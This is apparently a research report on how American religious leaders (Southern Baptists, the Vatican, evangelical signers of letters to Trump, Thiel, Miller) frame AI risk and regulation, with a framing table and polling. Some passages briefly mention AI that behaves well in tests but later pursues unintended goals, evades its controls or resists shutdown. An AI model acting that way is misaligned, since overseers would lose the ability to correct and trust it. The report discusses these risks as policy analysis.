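The ERLC's research team wrote *The Work of Our Hands* for pastors. It sets out a short theological framework, then works through twelve situations a church might face. In three of these, a church planter wants help with sermons, a woman on a long waiting list considers an AI counselling service, and a congregation with many new migrants wonders about live translation. The team approves of translation with human review, strongly discourages the counselling service, and says that AI must never replace a pastor's own study of the Bible.

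In the last case, parents discover that their lonely teenage son has been discussing sexuality and self-harm with a chatbot. The team recommends honest conversation, shared access to his devices, parental controls and professional help, and warns that a ban alone won't be enough. It comes closest to public policy here, telling policymakers, parents, educators, church leaders and technologists to "wake up" to what such attachments do to people, but it doesn't propose a law.

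The guide is advice from a denominational agency, and pastors may ignore it. On control, the team reassures readers that no technological development can catch God off guard, and calls these systems "merely machines". It also expected much of the hype to plateau over time, which has not happened so far. In September 2026, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

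The most recent Southern Baptist document is narrower still. On 10 April 2026 Lifeway Christian Resources, the SBC's publishing arm, brought pastors, professors and representatives of SBC bodies to its headquarters in Brentwood, Tennessee. According to The Baptist Paper's *New ministry statement on AI released for Baptist pastors, ministers* (2026), Jason Thacker, a professor at Southern Seminary who also directs the ERLC's research institute, was the main drafter of the resulting text. Thacker had already spoken for the 2019 statement as an ERLC official. Much of what Southern Baptists have published on AI has come through one small office, which helps explain why phrases such as "not morally neutral" recur.

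Lifeway's *Brentwood Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Christian Ministry* (2026) sets out seven principles for ministers. It says ministers should tell their congregations when they use AI, check what it produces, avoid passing off its work as their own and keep members' private information out of it. The statement ends by thanking the presidents of the six SBC seminaries and of the ERLC for "cooperation and support", which is weaker than a signature. It describes itself only as a way to begin conversations in churches.

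The Brentwood drafters do not ask governments to do anything. They do not discuss loss of control, except to say that God controls the development of AI and that nothing people create will surprise him. They cite a Lifeway survey in which 61% of Protestant churchgoers were concerned about AI, but the question was about its influence on Christianity, not human survival.

Lifeway published the statement on 8 June, the day before delegates met in Orlando. None of the eleven texts in the SBC's *Proposed Resolutions* for that meeting was about AI. The subjects included assisted suicide, antisemitism, immigration and political violence. The closest resolution, on the physically gathered church "in a Digital Age", would have delegates affirm that online participation alone cannot replace assembling in person and that baptism may not take place virtually. Delegates can also propose resolutions from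 the floor, so the list may not cover everything they discussed.

The 2026 guide for ministers doesn't discuss regulation, but this is weak evidence that Southern Baptists have lost interest in it. The 2019 and 2023 texts still stand, and a guide for ministers is unlikely to cover foreign policy. Still, the omission leaves a speaker who wants to warn a Baptist church about uncontrollable AI with very little official text to quote. The most useful lines are still those on governing authority from 2019, before ChatGPT existed.

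### The letter to the "AI President"

Evangelicals outside the SBC were the first to raise loss of control with the White House. On 21 May 2025, the Reverends Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez sent President Trump an open letter. Both had worked with him before. Perrigo's TIME article *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate* reports that Moore, who founded a public relations firm, served on the evangelical board of Trump's first campaign, and that Rodriguez, who leads the National Hispanic Christian Leadership Conference, spoke at the 2017 inauguration. Johnnie Moore is not Russell Moore, the former head of the ERLC.

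The Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, passed the letter to journalists and hosts it on its website as *Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025). The letter opens by praising Trump, calling him "the AI President" and saying that Divine Providence has made him the world's leader, in part to guide AI. Later it tells him that God has positioned him for "such a time as this". The phrase comes from the Book of Esther, where Mordecai uses it to persuade the queen to risk her life for her people, so readers who know the story will take it as a demand as well as a compliment.

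To show that the danger is real, Moore and Rodriguez cite people a Republican president might listen to, or at least know. They mention "our friend Elon Musk", Bill Gates on mass unemployment, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's remark that AI could plausibly end the world, and the newly elected Pope Leo XIV's choice of name. The letter also refers to hundreds of AI researchers who have signed warnings, but it does not mention effective altruists.

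The central request is that America move fast on AI for medicine and other practical uses, but refuse to build "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". No Southern Baptist document contains a request this direct. It could support a ban on such machines until someone learns to control them, or it could support building them once a company claims to have learned how. The text doesn't specify who would check that claim.

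They are just as firm about winning the race with other countries, writing, "There is no alternative. We must win." They say they want the AI revolution to accelerate responsibly, not slow down.

These two positions are compatible if the race is for better medicine, weapons and factories, because a country can lead in all of those with tools it controls, but they conflict if the race is to build a machine that outperforms people at everything. Perrigo noted that Trump had embraced the second kind of race, against China to artificial general intelligence, and that David Sacks warned that regulation would put America's position at risk. If China came close to building an uncontrollable system first, Moore and Rodriguez would have to choose between their two positions. They wrote that victory must not come "at any cost", which suggests that they would choose not to build such a system, but they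 proposed no treaty or other means of stopping a rival from building one.

The leaders suggest that Trump convene an advisory council, or give the job to an existing body, to consider what AI should do as well as what it can do. People of faith, ethicists and others without a commercial motive would take part. Trump could have agreed to this without restricting any company. Because the request is so modest, a loyal Republican can easily support the letter, and the leaders risked little by signing it.

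Fox News counted 18 pastors and faith leaders on the letter, while The Christian Post's *Evangelicals urge 'AI President' Trump to launch advisory council* mentioned about a dozen prominent evangelicals. The online list has since grown to 32 names, including a retired Church of England vicar. The most senior church official on it is Doug Clay, head of the Assemblies of God, a large Pentecostal denomination. Several of its ministers also signed, but no head of an SBC agency did. The letter therefore best reflects the views of Pentecostal and Hispanic evangelicals, whom the Southern Baptist texts do not represent.

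### A red line in Rome

Five months later, Johnnie Moore signed a stricter text, a joint statement on AI that Jewish and Christian leaders issued at a summit in Rome hosted by the American Security Foundation on 23 October 2025. According to Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders*, the other signers included Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals (NAE), Gabriel Salguero of the National Latino Evangelical Coalition, Rabbi David Bashevkin of the Jewish media project 18Forty and the Israeli writer Micah Goodman. Kristine Torjesen signed for BioLogos, an organisation that promotes harmony between evangelical faith and science.

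They drew a "collective moral red line" around superintelligence, saying nobody should build it "until we agree it is safe, controllable, and desired by the broader public". These conditions closely resemble those in the Future of Life Institute's statement from the same month, which the papal adviser Paolo Benanti signed.

In May, Moore had told the president that America must win and should not slow down. The Rome signers made no exception for a country that is ahead. They also added public consent as a condition, so even a perfectly controllable superintelligence would be off limits if most people did not want it. Of the three conditions, this one may appeal most to populists who complain that technology billionaires never asked them.

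The signers did not say how "we" would reach agreement, or what should happen to a company that crossed the line. But they asked for independent evaluation of AI systems, which would at least let outsiders see what a company was building.

Much of their text is about other matters. They ask that AI be accurate, transparent and private, and that it serve human dignity and the common good. They object to biased systems that harm vulnerable groups, and they refuse to "idolize or worship AI". The signers start from the United Nations' declaration of human rights and repeat Francis's request that technology respect the ecosystem, which may put off conservatives who distrust global institutions.

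Kim's signature matters most for this audience because the NAE is an umbrella body for many evangelical denominations and ministries. But the signature does not commit those members, and the SBC, which is separate from the NAE, had no part in it.

### The warnings of 2026

In July 2026 more than 1,300 staff of AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. Deseret News mentioned the letter in a September report on a church summit. The signers were especially worried about systems that design their own successors faster than anyone can understand or control, according to Fortune (2026), though they did not ask any company to slow down yet.

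Religious leaders could now point to people who build AI and shared their fears. But warnings from the industry can be hard to trust. Axios quoted Alex Bores, a New York legislator, as saying that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite.

British evangelicals have also questioned AI companies' motives. Early in September, an Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower AI race. Evangelicals Now's *AI takeover*, published on 15 September, asked Christian scientists and ministers for their views. Gavin Merrifield, who leads Christians in Science, was "a little cynical" about companies that began urging caution just as their investments looked shaky. John Wyatt of the AI Christian Partnership thought talk of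 extinction was overblown, but had little doubt that AI agents could do catastrophic damage to computer systems, especially in the hands of evil people.

The materials scientist David Watts called the inevitability of superintelligence a myth based on a materialist worldview. He argued that machines could replace humanity only by using robots, which need electricity, whereas people lived without it for millennia. He added that rival superintelligent factions would probably fight one another. His argument misses some of the dangers that worry researchers. Amodei's essay discussed AI-assisted biological weapons, which would not require an army of robots, and a war between machines could also endanger people. Watts's objection to the word "inevitable" is stronger, because people can decide not to build something.

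Two of the ministers drew on the story of the Tower of Babel, as Leo XIV had in his encyclical. David Wilkinson, an astrophysicist and minister, applied it to both the companies that promise utopia and the politicians and media who fear Armageddon. The group agreed that Christians should not simply reject AI.

In America, Russell Moore sided with the executives in this argument, at least about the danger. In *A New Era of AI Is Here*, Moore (2024) told Christians that the church was not ready for what was coming but should "fear no evil". His examples were a new version of ChatGPT and a robot priest that was removed from its role after saying Gatorade could be used for a baptism. By September 2026 he was writing about control. In *AI Tech Bros Seem Awful. They Might Be Telling Us the Truth*, Moore (2026) discussed the fact that the heads of the leading AI companies agree their systems are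 almost beyond human control, and asked why no one cares.

Moore's title implies that the people who run AI companies may be right even if churchgoers dislike them and distrust their motives. Matthew Adelstein defended effective altruist donors in much the same way. Both defences face the same difficulty, because many listeners judge an argument by who makes it. For example, Moore has criticised Trump since 2016 and left the ERLC in 2021, so many of the conservatives he would need to persuade stopped listening to him for reasons unrelated to AI.

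Other conservative Christian writers worried more about war. The Christian Post's *AI is arriving at the most dangerous possible moment* (2026), an opinion piece that also ran in the Family Research Council's news outlet, The Washington Stand, called AI a "force multiplier" at a time of extraordinary international strain. The Vatican expressed a similar concern in *Antiqua et Nova*, that AI will make existing conflicts deadlier.

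Some pastors have related AI to biblical prophecy. In *AI Has a God Problem*, Higgins (2026) interviewed Joseph Hutchinson for The Wall Street Journal. Hutchinson, 74, preaches to about 150 people at Gospel Light Baptist Church in Orangeburg, South Carolina. He told his congregation that "AI wants to be God" and linked the technology to the Book of Revelation. He raised the subject because members kept asking him about it, and he said that in roughly 50 years of preaching he had not heard so much anxiety about anything else, including wars and the economy.

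Hutchinson arrived at the idea that humans could lose control of AI without help from an AI safety group, but his version may not lead to the same politics as theirs. He said that as more people predict doom, more of them conclude that the Bible must have been right. A congregation that sees AI as the fulfilment of prophecy might fight it as evil, or might conclude that no law could stop what God has foretold.

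### Latter-day Saints, Orthodox Christians, Jews and Muslims

The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, whose American members lean strongly Republican, published principles for its own use of AI in March 2024. They cover spiritual connection, transparency, privacy and accountability. They are closer to the Brentwood Statement than to the Rome red line because they govern how a church uses AI, not what companies may build. Gerrit W. Gong, one of the church's apostles, has since spoken often about the technology's dangers and opportunities. Members regard apostles as prophets, so a warning from Gong has more formal authority in his church than one from Thacker or Moore would have among Baptists.

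The best-known Orthodox critic of AI in America is Paul Kingsnorth, an English novelist who joined the Orthodox Church in 2021 and holds no church office. He describes modern technology as a "machine" that remakes people without their consent. Russell Moore interviewed him for a Christianity Today podcast about why AI can feel "less like a tool and more like a presence" and how religious communities might resist it. Many evangelicals would find it easier to believe that AI has a spiritual presence behind it than that it has misaligned goals. Secular researchers would reject the spiritual explanation, even if they agreed that the system was dangerous.

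Jewish and Muslim leaders have mostly spoken through joint texts with Christians. Bashevkin signed the red line in Rome, and his project has a following among Orthodox Jews, the most Republican group of American Jews. In January 2023, Rabbi Eliezer Simha Weisz of Israel's Chief Rabbinate Council and the Muslim jurist Abdallah bin Bayyah had joined the Vatican in endorsing the Rome Call. Bin Bayyah matters to some American conservatives because he taught Hamza Yusuf, a Californian scholar who served on a human rights commission in Trump's first administration. The Rome Call does not address loss of control, so American Muslims can learn little about superintelligence from his endorsement.

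Mainline Protestant churches have a different audience, and their leaders tend to be to the left of most evangelicals. Deseret News attended a summit in Nashville where Episcopalians, Lutherans, Presbyterians and Methodists, whose denominations have more than 12 million members, discussed AI. Jace Martinez of the Evangelical Lutheran Church in America defended "holy inefficiency", the slow work through which he believes God forms people. Southern Baptists, who disagree with these churches about women pastors and much else, make the same point in the Brentwood Statement, which describes ministry as messy and time-consuming.

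### Evangelicals who want Christians to build AI

Many evangelicals see AI first as a way to spread the gospel. Bulldog News' *The Automatic Faith Project* (2025) reported that some religious leaders see its arrival as a "Gutenberg moment". The comparison is compelling to Protestants because the printing press spread Luther's writings across Germany and put Bibles into ordinary homes. On this view, a church that refuses AI makes the same mistake as a sixteenth-century bishop who left printing to his opponents.

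The most prominent advocate is Pat Gelsinger, a former chief executive of Intel. In 2025 he became executive chairman of Gloo, a company that sells technology to churches. Gloo develops AI meant to reflect Christian values and tests how well other companies' models support human flourishing, including faith. Gelsinger argues that believers should help shape AI early in its development, because otherwise people with other beliefs will decide how a chatbot answers a teenager's question about God.

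Others have practical reasons. At the Nashville summit, a Presbyterian pastor from rural Iowa said he had coded an app in about 45 minutes so that each of the 19 students on a youth trip could order tacos within a budget. He said such shortcuts gave him more time with people. The same could be true for a missionary who uses a machine translator or a part-time pastor with no secretary.

None of this requires building superintelligence. In one letter, Moore and Rodriguez boasted of the "very latest technology" in their ministries and rejected machines that nobody can control. The two are harder to separate commercially, because developers of Christian applications often build on models from the large AI companies, and their products improve when those companies train more capable systems. An evangelical entrepreneur who opposes uncontrollable AI may therefore still lose money if the government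 slows frontier AI development.

The ERLC's research team imagines such an entrepreneur in its guide for churches, a church member who owns a technology company and wants to train a Bible AI on his church's sermons, staff meetings and written procedures. The team tells the pastor to encourage him, because the industry needs more Christians, and then to ask whether he expects to profit. It also advises the pastor to keep staff meeting notes out of the training data.

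## Which risks do religious leaders stress, and which do they leave out?

A pastor who warns about AI may be thinking of lonely teenagers, lost jobs or the beast in Revelation. Framing, the choice of which aspect of a risk to put first, affects what listeners ask of their legislators. For example, parents who worry about chatbots can demand an age limit, but a company can obey it while training a superintelligence.

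The table compares six texts that religious leaders addressed to governments or the public, and leaves out guides for ministers. A framing is "central" if it has its own titled section or article, or if the main argument or request depends on it. It is "mentioned" if at least one sentence raises it, even to deny the danger, and "absent" if no sentence does. A sentence counts towards loss of control only if it concerns AI that people may be unable to correct or that displaces humanity, which excludes decisions to rely on a machine. A sentence counts towards the end times only if it connects AI with the end of the world, or affirms that God's plan for history will withstand AI. "Raised" means that the framing appears but its weight has not yet been coded, and a dash marks a cell that has not been coded at all.

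| Framing | Evangelical principles (2019) | SBC resolution (2023) | Vatican note (2025) | Moore and Rodriguez letter (2025) | Rome statement (2025) | *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image of God, dignity | central | central | central | – | raised | central |
| Idolatry, Babel | mentioned | absent | central | – | raised | raised |
| Children, family, companions | central | absent | central | – | – | – |
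| Meaning of work | central | mentioned | central | raised | – | raised |
| War, concentrated power | central | mentioned | central | – | – | raised |
| Loss of control | mentioned | absent | mentioned | central | central | – |
| End times | mentioned | mentioned | absent | – | – | – |

Loss of control is coded as central only in the two joint statements of 2025. Both had help from outside the churches. The Future of Life Institute publicised the letter to Trump, and the American Security Foundation hosted the Rome summit. The 2019 statement is coded as "mentioned" only because its signers deny that anything people create could replace humanity. Timing explains some of the difference, because both Southern Baptist texts are older, but the Vatican published its note less than four months before the letter.

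### Human dignity

Catholics and Southern Baptists both start from the belief that people are made in the image of God, which gives them a worth that does not depend on ability. This doctrine also gives Christians a reason to oppose human extinction, though clergy seldom mention it. Someone who values intelligence above all might accept the end of humanity if cleverer machines replaced it, but a Christian who holds this belief would call that a catastrophe however clever the machines were. Posthumanists expect technology to change people until they are no longer really human, and the Vatican departments criticise them in a footnote for treating the body as an obstacle.

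Laws based on dignity would mostly regulate decisions about people. The departments object to choosing patients for treatment mainly by cost (paragraph 75) and to "social scoring", in which software rates people by their past behaviour (paragraph 94). A legislature could require a person to make such decisions and answer for them. That rule would apply to simple and advanced programs alike, and would not limit how capable a system may become.

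Dignity also suits leaders who want to sound hopeful. Kim, the president of the National Association of Evangelicals, used it in The Wall Street Journal in July 2026. *A Christian Vision for the Future of AI* (Kim, 2026) begins with AI's "transformational opportunities", and Kim calls for a "pro-human worldview" to direct them. He introduced the Rome statement, which he had signed, as a declaration that AI must be ethical and that people of faith must help make it so. This was gentler than introducing it by its red line around superintelligence.

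### Idolatry and Babel

Several Christian writers think it would be worse for people to worship AI than for AI to rebel. The blogger religionprof (2026) took this view in September in *Religion And Rogue AI*, on the religion site Patheos. So did Robert Maginnis, a retired army officer, in The Washington Stand, the Family Research Council's news outlet. He wrote that the deepest danger is people surrendering "dependencies God never intended them to relinquish". He compared AI's admirers to the craftsman in Isaiah who burns half a tree for firewood, carves the other half into a god and asks it to save him.

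This framing appeals to both Catholics and conservative evangelicals, but the remedy they propose is usually spiritual. Another article in The Washington Stand complained that people consult the algorithm before Scripture, their pastor or a friend, and responded with the Apostle John's command to "test the spirits", which requires no change in the law.

The objection to idolatry could support a halt to developing superintelligence, whatever the probability of catastrophe. If it is wrong to build a substitute for God, and some companies are trying to build one, they should stop even if the machine would be perfectly safe. An effective altruist who lowered their estimate of the risk from 10% to 0.1% would have much less reason to support a halt, but a Christian who relied on this argument would have just as much. The story of Babel fits a halt especially well, because in Genesis God stops the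 builders before they finish.

The second premise is the problem. Most developers describe their product as a tool, and idolatry is a fault of the worshipper, so the same system could be an idol to one user and a tool to another. Regulators also can't use the argument to decide how capable a model may be before a company has to stop training it. Because the First Amendment prevents Congress from outlawing idolatry, legislators persuaded by the argument would have to write a law about something else, such as safety.

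Maginnis has a more practical worry about authority. In The Patriot Post's *Who Will Write the Theology of the AI Age?* (2026), he asks whose judgement shapes a chatbot's answer about forgiveness. Anthropic consulted clergy and academics from more than 15 religious and cultural groups about its chatbot, Claude, but Maginnis points out that the company alone decides which convictions shape it. He also cites the anthropologist Webb Keane, who warns that moral rules taken out of the traditions that give them meaning may favour some religions and distort others. Christians who share this concern could demand that companies publish the rules they train into their models, or pay for a Christian chatbot, but neither would slow the development of advanced AI.

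### Children and companions

The family framing is the easiest to explain to a congregation. Christians believe that God made people for relationships with him and with one another, so a machine that replaces a friend or spouse harms the user even when the user enjoys it. The evangelical signers of 2019 devoted an article to sexuality and rejected AI as a substitute for intimacy between husband and wife. The Vatican departments call it immoral to use AI to deceive people in relationships, including sexual ones (paragraph 62).

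Clergy also meet families affected by AI. Chow reports that Father Michael Baggot, a professor in Rome, counselled Megan Garcia after the death of her son, Sewell Setzer, who had developed a romantic obsession with a chatbot and took his own life in 2024. But Baggot also advises Magisterium AI, a chatbot that answers questions about Catholicism, and likes that it is available at hours when no priest is.

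This framing leads easily to age limits, parental controls, a duty to tell users they are talking to a machine, and liability when a product harms a child. In 2025 a coalition that included the NAE asked the House of Representatives to restrain chatbots. But the framing does not imply a halt to superintelligence. A company could exclude everyone under 18 and continue its research, and a dangerous model used only inside its own laboratories would have no child users to protect.

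Child-safety laws might still help AI safety groups indirectly. A state that makes companies test their products, keep records and pay for harm gains officials who know how to inspect an AI company, and it could later expand what they inspect. But it might equally pass one popular law about chatbots and do nothing more, so clergy who want more than an age limit have to ask for it separately.

### Work

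Many Christians see work as part of a good life, and not only as a punishment, because in Genesis God puts Adam in the garden to tend it before the Fall. Baggot told Chow that it isn't enough to "throw money" at displaced workers and tell them to get out of the way. The Vatican departments trace the danger to what Francis called the technocratic paradigm, the belief that technology alone can solve every problem. They write that where efficiency is the highest value, "the cost of humanity must be cut" (paragraph 68).

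This argument supports limits on advanced AI more strongly than it may seem to. Loss of control would mean the companies had failed to build what they intended, but their success could itself end most paid work. A listener who considers rogue AI science fiction can still object to a system designed to do every job. Populists, union members and Catholic bishops could all make that objection without agreeing on how likely extinction is.

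But legislators can protect work without restricting the most capable models. They could tax automation, require human teachers and nurses, or strengthen unions. The departments expect AI to create some jobs and free workers for more innovative tasks (paragraph 66), so they would probably judge its effects industry by industry. Protecting work requires a halt only if one thinks that no such protection could last once a machine can do everything more cheaply.

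### War and concentrated power

Catholic teaching permits war only as a last resort in legitimate self-defence. The Vatican departments argue in paragraph 99 that autonomous weapons weaken this limit by making war easier to wage and could start a destabilising arms race. They also discuss existential risk and, two paragraphs later, ask for a "clear stand" against any use of technology that "inherently" endangers people's lives or dignity.

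Advocates of a halt could cite that sentence in support, provided they can defend the word "inherently". A weapon that selects its own victims threatens life by design. Superintelligence would also be inherently threatening if nobody could build it safely, as many safety researchers believe, but not if the danger came only from careless companies or malicious users. The departments do not settle this, and their next recommendation concerns the military.

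Arms control is also the closest precedent for an international halt, since rival governments would have to agree on limits and check each other's compliance. Christians who supported nuclear treaties are familiar with this problem. But the precedent would need to cover commercial laboratories too, and the religious texts on weapons rarely apply it to them.

Clergy who address concentrated power have two targets, large companies and governments. The departments worry that a few large companies could take most of the value AI creates (paragraph 64), which supports competition law, independent evaluation and public oversight. But conservatives fear concentrated government power at least as much. The Catholic principle of subsidiarity addresses this by leaving decisions to the smallest body able to make them well. The departments apply it to AI in paragraph 110, giving tasks to individuals,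 families, companies, governments and international organisations. Subsidiarity gives Catholics a reason to defend state AI laws against preemption. It would also permit an international limit on superintelligence, because no state legislature can stop a laboratory in another country.

### Loss of control

Even the leaders who warn of uncontrollable machines rarely explain how people would lose control. The Vatican departments do not discuss systems that behave well during tests but later pursue unintended goals, or AI that designs its own successors. In paragraph 104 they write that humanity is "increasingly ceding control" of the world's resources to machines, but this describes people handing over control, which they could presumably stop doing.

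Part of the reason is surely that clergy write about what they know. A priest has met grieving parents and unemployed parishioners but has probably never watched a model deceive an evaluator. Theology also contributes. In paragraph 111, the departments quote the philosopher Nicholas Berdyaev, who thought it "unworthy to transfer responsibility from man to a machine", and conclude that the challenges of a technological society are ultimately spiritual. A writer who holds that view will look first for a human sin and may see a story in which the machine itself causes the disaster as an excuse.

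The same principle can lead to a much stricter conclusion. The departments insist that human decision-makers bear ultimate responsibility for decisions made with AI (paragraph 44). People cannot exercise that responsibility over a system that nobody can correct. On this reasoning, it would be wrong to build such a system until its makers could show they would keep control, even if the chance of disaster were small. The departments do not draw this conclusion, and a critic could reply that people already depend on markets and power grids that no single person controls. But the argument uses Catholic premises, does not depend on an estimate of the probability of extinction, and supports the condition in the Rome statement.

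Some religious leaders object mainly to the pace of AI. Chow reports that Nina Lutz, a doctoral student at the University of Washington, interviewed 40 faith leaders about technology. Many told her they were troubled by the drive to push AI through as fast as possible and felt that religious and other communities were being left behind. Such leaders might well support a slowdown, but a seat on an advisory council could also satisfy them.

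### When prophecy has already fixed the outcome

End-times preaching can hold the attention of people who don't read policy papers. Joseph Hutchinson, the South Carolina pastor who linked AI to the Book of Revelation, was answering questions from his congregation.

However, a listener who expects the end times foretold in prophecy may take a report that a model has evaded its controls as proof that the preacher was right, a reaction Hutchinson described to Higgins. A safety advocate would see the same report as a reason to act before another model evades its controls. The listener may instead feel more certain and less inclined to write to a senator, because if God has fixed the outcome, the urgent task is to save souls.

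People who believe in end-times prophecy can still work to prevent catastrophe. Canopy Forum's *AI Regulation and the Risk of Ideological Capture*, a 2025 essay by the legal scholar Isaac Barnes May, notes that the evangelist Billy Graham predicted in 1951 that the world would end within two years. Graham later supported nuclear arms reduction, and in 1982 he travelled to Moscow for a religious conference against nuclear war. He could expect Christ's return and still support disarmament because he did not claim to know that God had chosen nuclear war as the means. A pastor could likewise preach about AI as a danger that resembles those in Revelation but that Christians have a duty to resist.

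Pastors who preach on AI may also give worried people something to do. Higgins quoted one observer who thought churches were especially good at turning fear of institutions into advocacy for a community. But an audience that has just heard that AI "wants to be God" still needs to hear which policies to ask for, such as licensing or independent testing, because Revelation doesn't cover them.

### Thiel's Antichrist

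Peter Thiel also starts from biblical prophecy but reaches the opposite political conclusion. In lectures in San Francisco that ended in October 2025, he described the Antichrist as someone who gains power by promising to save the world from catastrophe. He argues that people who fear extinction will accept controls they would otherwise refuse, and that controls on AI would have to apply everywhere, since one free country could build what the others had banned. In his view, a government able to enforce them everywhere would be a world tyranny. He connects this with Paul's warning in 1 Thessalonians that destruction will come while people are saying "peace and safety".

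May writes in Canopy Forum that Thiel imagined a figure like Greta Thunberg, the climate activist, or Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who argues that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. Thiel once funded Yudkowsky's research institute and started a series of conferences with him. Thiel later developed the argument with co-author Sam Wolfe in First Things, a magazine that many conservative Catholics read.

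Thiel's fear has some basis, because a worldwide halt would require inspectors, and a power that could inspect every large data centre could abuse its access. But this doesn't show that restricting AI leads to a world state. Governments have banned chemical weapons and accepted inspections of their factories without creating one, and narrower rules, such as an age limit for chatbots in Texas, don't bring one closer. A company or country that controlled a superintelligence might also gain the power he fears without having to frighten people into granting it. Thiel, a co-founder of Palantir and an investor in technology companies, would lose money if governments restricted AI, although that does not make his argument wrong.

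Andrea Sparks, who co-founded a Texas group that campaigns against the exploitation of children online, told Chow that Thiel's comments "blew my mind". She answered with the commandments to love God and one another, and said AI companions draw people away from both. Her reply will persuade parents, but it doesn't address Thiel's point about world government. The Vatican departments offer a better answer, subsidiarity, which gives each level of government a limited task instead of giving everything to the highest. Catholics would still have to explain how that fits with Francis's call for a binding international treaty, the kind of agreement Thiel distrusts.

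Thiel and Hutchinson draw on the same tradition, but Hutchinson says AI wants to take God's place, while Thiel suspects the people who want to stop AI. A churchgoer who hears both will probably choose between them on other grounds, such as trust in the speaker or dislike of technology companies.

### A psychologist among the national conservatives

Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor at the University of New Mexico who describes himself as a conservative, used much of the clergy's vocabulary but asked for far more than most clergy do. He spoke in September 2025 at the National Conservatism conference in Washington, where priests, ministers and rabbis gave blessings at the sessions. The conference had about 1,200 registered attendees, many of them officials or staff in the Trump administration.

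He began with extinction, but said that many people find the risk too speculative or distant to worry about. He therefore spent most of his talk on what superintelligence would do even if it worked as the companies hoped. He said it would tutor children in its makers' values, put every adult out of work, leave families dependent on state payments, and provide artificial lovers that no human partner could match. It would also become a "sand-god", named after the raw material of silicon chips, for developers who had abandoned traditional religion.

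Miller then asked for a worldwide halt, enforced by treaties, and a campaign to stigmatise anyone who tried to build superintelligence. He answered the objection that China would build it first by saying that the United States and China were racing towards a cliff. Once both understood that, he argued, neither would gain by cheating, because an American superintelligence would ruin America too. His argument assumes that both governments would come to the same view of the danger, which is the hardest part of any such agreement.

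Pastors usually blame today's chatbots for harms to children, work and faith, so they ask for rules about chatbots. Miller argued that superintelligence itself would cause these harms, so he called for a halt. Clergy could make the same argument without adopting his tone. They would have to persuade listeners that superintelligence is coming soon, and some of the complaints could still be resolved without a halt. For example, a company could respond to complaints that an AI tutor teaches San Francisco's values by selling one that teaches Tennessee's.

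Miller also uses religion differently than they do. For the Vatican, AI matters because of what God made human beings to be. In his talk, Miller listed religion as one of five things national conservatives care about, along with survival, education, work and marriage, and most of his argument doesn't depend on it. He called developers "apostates", although he also described most of them as atheists, who may never have held the faith he accused them of betraying. A campaign of ostracism leaves developers little of the room to change their minds that a priest has to give sinners. Leo XIV, by contrast, presented his encyclical alongside a co-founder of Anthropic.

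### Is the fear of extinction a rival religion?

Miller called the builders of superintelligence a cult that expects the end of the old world. Others make the same charge against the people who warn about superintelligence. *Building God, Fearing Doom* (Woodward, 2026) introduced a Religion News Service podcast that treats both groups as having belief systems, with the builders promising the end of disease and perhaps of death, and those who warn foreseeing the end of civilisation.

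May's essay in Canopy Forum makes the charge most carefully. It applies a legal test for religion to effective altruists and to rationalists, members of an online movement devoted to better reasoning. The test comes from a judge's opinion in *Malnak v. Yogi*, a 1979 case about Transcendental Meditation. A judge applying it asks whether a set of beliefs addresses ultimate questions, is comprehensive, and has outward signs such as rituals or clergy.

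May finds ultimate questions in predictions of extinction or immortality, and in the theory, popular with some of the movement's members, that the world is a computer simulation. He takes their shared books as evidence of a comprehensive system. For rituals, he points to the pledge to give away 10% of one's income, the same share as a tithe, but he admits that rituals are the hardest part of the test for the movement to pass. He wants policymakers to listen to its members as they would listen to Quakers on war, with respect but aware of where their advice comes from.

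Much of this is fair as a description of a subculture. People who live among others who expect superintelligence soon, read the same few authors and give to the same charities may find the prediction more convincing than they would from the evidence alone. Christians who know how a congregation sustains a belief are well placed to recognise this pattern. May notes that a New York Times podcast presented the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo as an AI researcher without mentioning his links to effective altruism.

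Yet the resemblance has no bearing on whether the warning is true. Researchers can test whether a model resists being switched off, and change their minds when it does not. They cannot test in the same way whether superintelligence would kill everyone, so the comparison with prophecy applies more to confident dates and percentages than to the claim that control may fail. Belief in the danger also extends well beyond one movement. Many who now share it, including the evangelicals and rabbis who signed the Rome statement, do not believe that the world is a simulation or that technology will abolish death.

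If conservative Christians take the charge to mean that AI safety is a false religion, they may reject its warnings along with its beliefs. If they decide instead that the false religion belongs to the companies, they have a reason to oppose superintelligence that doesn't depend on effective altruism. May follows the philosopher John Rawls, who held that citizens should justify laws with reasons others can share. That standard applies to clergy too, and a bishop who tells Congress that superintelligence is an idol has not yet given an atheist a reason to ban it.

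## What do religious conservatives already think about AI?

Conservative churchgoers seem to worry about AI roughly as much as other Americans, so a pastor who simply tells them to worry will change little. But few voters of any kind rank AI near the top of their concerns when choosing a candidate.

Polls on AI measure at least four things that headlines often conflate: general worry, worry about catastrophe, support for regulation, and how much the issue affects people's votes. A voter may feel uneasy about chatbots without expecting a catastrophe. She may also want Congress to regulate AI companies but choose a senator based on grocery prices.

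Pollsters have asked churchgoers about their general worry about AI, but on the other three topics they have mostly published results by party. Republicans therefore have to serve as a rough substitute for religious conservatives, since many Republicans seldom go to church and most Black Protestants vote Democratic.

### General worry

In June 2025, half of Republicans and 51% of Democrats said the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited (Pew Research Center, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*). A year later, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults the same question and found that 52% were more concerned, up from 37% in 2021, while 9% were more excited and 37% were equally concerned and excited.

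University of Wisconsin researchers also found little difference between the parties when they surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025. Asked how risky AI would be for society, 47% of Republicans and 49% of Democrats chose one of the two highest ratings on a five-point scale (Eom, Mackey et al., 2026, *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*).

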